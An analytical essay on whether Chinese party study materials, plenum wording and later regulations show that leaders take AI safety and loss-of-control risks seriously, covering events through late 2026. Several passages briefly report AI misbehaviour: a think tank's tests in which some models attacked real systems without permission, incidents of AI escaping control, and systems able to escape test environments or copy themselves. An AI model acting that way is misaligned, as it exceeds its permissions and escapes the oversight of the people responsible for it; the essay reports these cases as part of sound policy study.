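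Some readers take the commentary as a sign of what leaders think. They assume that leaders control what goes into officials' study materials, and that a danger is included only if someone at the top cares about it. Others consider it routine because the party warns of danger so often. Chinese officials read about risks in banking, food, floods and foreign ideas, and one more warning is easy to add and doesn't commit anyone to act.

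Another reading is that the party's publishers and schools explain decisions the party has already made. On this view, the texts show what officials should repeat but not what leaders thought before they decided, so they add no evidence beyond the decision itself.

### The argument over the guide

The Economist asked in its headline whether Xi was an "AI doomer", someone who believes that unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence. It called the plenum his clearest signal yet that he took the doomers' concerns seriously.

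Besides the guide, it cited the influence that scientists who fear AI had with the party, above all Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Xi sent Yao a letter in June 2024 praising his work on AI. A month later, Yao said AI was a greater threat to human existence than nuclear or biological weapons. A state body had also begun to fund research on aligning AI with human values.

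This argument has two weaknesses. Xi's praise for Yao's work doesn't show that he shares Yao's fears, and the claim that Xi edited the guide has no known source. The Economist also reported plenty of evidence against the argument. The science minister, Yin Hejun, had written that development was China's greatest source of security. Most security officials worried more about falling behind America, and a national AI law had dropped off that year's agenda because departments disagreed.

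Sheehan, writing the same month, claimed less. He thought concern about extreme risks was spreading from scientists to policymakers, but he was wary of guessing at motives. For example, China signed the declaration of the 2023 British safety summit, but it may have done so only to stay included in international discussions. He noted that Chinese advisers often invoke an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

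Sheehan thought the official explanations of the plenum gave mixed signals, so he proposed watching what the state did. One sign would be regulators requiring developers to pass tests by specialist laboratories. A stronger sign would be a Chinese equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. His account is more useful than one based on the tone of official statements, because later events can be evidence against it.

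A commenter on an internet forum dismissed the evidence almost entirely, arguing that only a few sentences in Party documents reveal what the leadership wants. The rest are for show, or let officials claim later that they had thought of a problem. The commenter said the line about growth sounded like Xi's usual pairing of the economy with security. If it did concern AI, the commenter thought "safety" would mostly mean chatbots that voice approved opinions.

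The commenter was right that the language is familiar, but had not found the guide, and its text is evidence against both guesses. The line appears in an entry on regulating AI, so journalists did not lift it from a general passage on the economy. That entry also does not mention the political content of chatbots. The commenter admitted that the phrase about the fate of all mankind was hard to explain as routine language.

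A deeper problem with the commenter's theory is that it gives no way to tell a meaningful sentence from filler, so a sceptic can call any inconvenient sentence filler. It is also odd to claim that placing AI beside natural disasters shows indifference, because China has a whole ministry for emergencies.

The guide is best read as an explanation of a decision that the Central Committee had already made. But the resolution only calls for an oversight system, while the guide also gives reasons for one. Those reasons show what two party publishers thought they could safely say in support of the decision. They are weaker evidence of what Xi thinks.

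### Five checks on the call for oversight

Later events offer a better test than the tone of a sentence. The table sets out five things to look for.

| Check | Points to a real priority | Points to routine |
|---|---|---|
| New phrase | Senior leaders have not used the wording before | The sentence is a stock formula |
| Author's rank | The author can order others to act | The author can only comment |
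| Repetition | Departments apply the idea to their own work | Outlets copy the same sentence |
| Budget or body | Somebody has money, staff or the power to stop a project | Nobody is responsible |
| Change from earlier wording | Demands become more specific | Old words reappear in a new document |

The last two deserve the most weight, because words are cheap and institutions are not.

#### Wording and rank

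The July 2024 clause narrowly passes the check for a new phrase. Xi had asked for safe AI in 2018, but The Economist noted that the plenum was the first to call for monitoring of AI safety. Xi's April 2025 demand for monitoring, early warning and emergency response also passes only narrowly, because parts of it had already appeared in lesser documents. Wagner and Zhou concluded in Webster and Loke's collection that his speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position.

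The Central Committee itself issued the clause, and other senior leaders soon took up AI risk. According to AI Safety in China, Xi made AI safety part of national security at a Politburo study session on 28 February 2025. A month earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, executive vice premier Ding Xuexiang had called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino". Chinese officials rarely use that term for a specific risk, and in finance its use has sometimes accompanied government action. But Ding was addressing a foreign audience, and senior leaders put their names to statements on almost everything.

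#### Repetition

On 9 October 2026, the party and the cabinet issued joint guidelines on advanced industries. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that they call for monitoring, risk-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". This wording is almost the same as Xi's from eighteen months earlier. The repetition shows that the instruction was still in force, but not that anyone had worked out how to follow it.

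State media wrote much more about AI escaping control after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. CCTV discussed the incident on 27 September, after a UN scientific panel had published a briefing on it. Four days later, *Science and Technology Daily* asked whether AI development should slow down. The article gave both sides but quoted no Chinese official, company or researcher, so readers could take the question as an American one.

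Hu Naying, of a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote in Xinhua's daily newspaper on 28 October that the incidents did not prove AI was generally out of control. But in the think tank's own tests, some advanced models attacked real systems without permission under certain conditions. Hu also admitted that China's methods for testing highly autonomous AI still needed work.

These articles show that Chinese media can discuss the danger openly. They were published after a public incident and a speech by Xi, so they are poor evidence that leaders were worried before then. Zhong Yan's essay on *Qiushi*'s website listed all four points of that speech a week after Xi gave it.

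When government departments repeat an idea, that reveals more about what leaders think, because the departments have to carry it out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the state planning commission called for faster work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. Concordia AI considered this slightly more specific than the commission's brief reference a year earlier.

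#### Bodies and money

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, in February 2025, seven months after the plenum. This looks like the strong signal Sheehan had described, but the association has no laboratory and does not test models itself, though some of its members do. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad, and they think the government backed it mostly to take part in global discussions. Its exact tie to the government is unclear.

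A newer working group on AI safety standards has a clearer domestic task. It can write requirements but has no power to close a laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the group first met on 31 March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Lab and asked members to anticipate the risks of the most advanced systems. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the police ministry.

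Stronger powers may follow. A cabinet meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 29 June 2026 called for better testing and certification systems. The consultancy Trivium China concluded in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that Beijing was "getting ready to gate model releases", meaning companies would need approval before releasing a model. That was a forecast, and the sources for this section do not show that such a requirement exists.

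The sources checked give no budget figures for AI safety. The Economist mentioned research grants, and an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* mentions "AI safety funding", but neither gives an amount. Without budget figures, it is hard to tell whether anyone could enforce strict rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* (2026) makes a similar point about the talks with Washington, arguing that the leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models and set thresholds.

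#### From a clause to rules

The early results were mostly voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed safety commitments in December 2024, and the legislature promised only more research on an AI law in its March 2025 report. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 added an article on AI. According to AI Safety in China, it says the state will support research and improve ethics guidelines, risk monitoring and oversight. These are tasks for the government rather than detailed duties for developers.

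Rules for AI agents went further in May 2026. Three agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China had also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested that the voluntary framework of September 2025 could preview such standards, which is apparently what happened with agents.

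City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the agent policy also sets a target of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027. Health care and public safety will face mandatory standards, registration and recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. The article gives no numerical target for safety.

A general AI law is taking longer. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reports that the vice minister of justice called comprehensive AI legislation a priority for 2026. On 3 November, a planning official was still promising to speed up both that legislation and safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

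The October 2026 guidelines also suggest which failures worry the leadership most. They include a threat to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment, but Reuters reports no matching threat for neglecting AI safety. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* adds that the guidelines create no detailed regulatory system and leave standards and enforcement to government agencies.

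On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed banning exports of AI that is very good at hacking, escaping test environments or copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the restrictions would help keep AI under human control. But the draft rule covers only exports, so it wouldn't stop the same system from escaping inside China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that China has recently used its list of controlled technologies mainly as leverage over other countries.

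#### What the checks show about 2024

As of late 2026, the plenum's one clause has led to specific demands on developers, a working group on standards and a mandatory standard that is still being prepared. The commenter's view that none of this was seriously meant therefore looks wrong. But the response has been slow, and it was designed not to hold back industry.

Xi was not necessarily worried about runaway AI as early as 2024. Agents became far more capable over the next two years, and officials may have been reacting to that. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the leaders' agenda, largely because the technology had changed, but that the leaders "haven't made up their mind". This fits the record better than the theory that the leaders are doomers or the theory that the commentary is filler.

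The resolution and the rules that followed would support the same conclusions without entry 97 of the study guide.

### Do Study Times articles come before policy?

The search found no study that tests whether articles in *Study Times* precede policy, on AI or any other subject. The closest research concerns the *People's Daily*. *The “Value” of Propaganda* argues that a government has to prepare the public for new policies, so changes in official newspapers can reveal those policies in advance. Its method is to train software on past issues to predict which articles are on the front page. If the predictions suddenly become much less or much more accurate, the editors' priorities have probably changed.

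The same idea could apply to *Study Times*, because officials may need to be prepared even earlier than the public. But the paper has many outside authors, so it is harder to tell whether a change in its articles reflects new priorities or different contributors.

Its articles also do not necessarily reflect an agreed line. Chen reports in *Abandoning 'class struggle' central to China's achievements, paper says in rebuke* that *Study Times* directly rebutted another central party publication that had revived the idea of class struggle. *Chinese Politics Since Hu Jintao and the Origin of Xi Jinping's Strongman Rule* (2023) treats such disagreements as signs of struggles between the party's left and right. On that theory, an article might show what one camp wants but not whether it will win.

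Foreign notes on the paper sometimes don't clearly distinguish articles that repeat what leaders have already said from articles that give early signs of policy. CSIS describes an article on finance as both echoing Xi's recent emphasis and "signaling policy priorities". If Xi had already stressed the subject, readers learned little new about his priorities from the article.

The AI articles described earlier follow policy too. Li Chunyan's call for stricter checks came after the 2023 rules on generative AI, and Zhang Donggang took his main idea from Xi. Weng Chunlu, whose paper appeared elsewhere, wrote about AI escaping human control a year before Xi's July 2026 speech, but nine months after the regulator's first framework. A proper test would also have to count the proposals that were never adopted, since people tend to forget those.

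Scientists may be a better source of early signs. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Xi does not set all Chinese policy and that leading intellectuals help shape it. The safety association's history supports this, because its members were warning about extreme risks before the government backed them.

### What do officials take from their training?

The search found no study of what officials learn about AI at party schools, or of whether training changes how they handle any other risk. Such studies may exist, especially in Chinese.

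The closest evidence is about the Politburo's study sessions. Gore (2021), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, concludes that under Xi they are becoming a venue for "policy signalling or political charade" more than for genuine learning. He argues that Xi already knows what he wants to do, unlike earlier leaders, who worked out their course as they went. His conclusion is hard to apply to a county official taking a course, who may know little about AI and have a practical reason to listen.

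To find out whether a course changes officials' views on AI risk, a researcher could ask them to rank the risks before and after it, and compare their answers with those of similar officials who had not yet attended. Attendance records and reading lists cannot show this. Some officials would give the approved answer whatever they believed, so it would also help to check what they did later, such as whether they added AI failures to a city's emergency plan.

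### What foreign readers change

Translation can make a text sound more alarming than it is. VOA calls AI "super intelligence" throughout its report on the October 2026 guidelines, because the Trump administration prefers that term. The guidelines cover ordinary uses of AI in phones, cars and factories, but an English reader could think China's leaders had issued instructions on machines much smarter than people.

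Journalists also add their own framing. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the planning official's remarks of 3 November, presents the coming standards as a defence against loss of control. The remarks it attributes to him cover data, computing power, safety incidents and jobs, but not AI escaping its operators.

The impression readers get of Chen Yixin's September 2026 article depends heavily on which parts a summary selects. *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, covers his concerns from false content to war. The Straits Times put his warning about American models in an article on AI escaping human control, although he was worried about attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

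Campaigners select quotations more openly. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a memo from MIRI, an American research institute that warns AI could cause human extinction. It gathers Chinese statements that show a desire to cooperate, including Xi's line on loss of control. The memo is useful for finding quotations, but it cannot show how often Chinese leaders talk about safety compared with growth, because MIRI looked only for statements about safety and cooperation.

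Some Western observers made the opposite mistake and expected fear of AI to hold the party back. A participant in the forum discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* calls the belief that "the ccp is scared of AI" a failed prediction. In Webster and Loke's collection, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute had warned against a similar assumption. She thought Beijing would accept very advanced AI as long as it helped the economy and had basic safety mechanisms.

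Chinese authors may also write with foreign readers in mind. Chinascope's *The Communist Party’s News Releases Are Meant to Shape Public Opinion* summarises a 2007 *Study Times* article on how party news releases could guide opinion in China and overseas. Xi's speech to the World AI Conference, which has an official English translation, clearly had a foreign audience. Entry 97 probably did not, so the guide may be more candid than the speech, though it is less authoritative.
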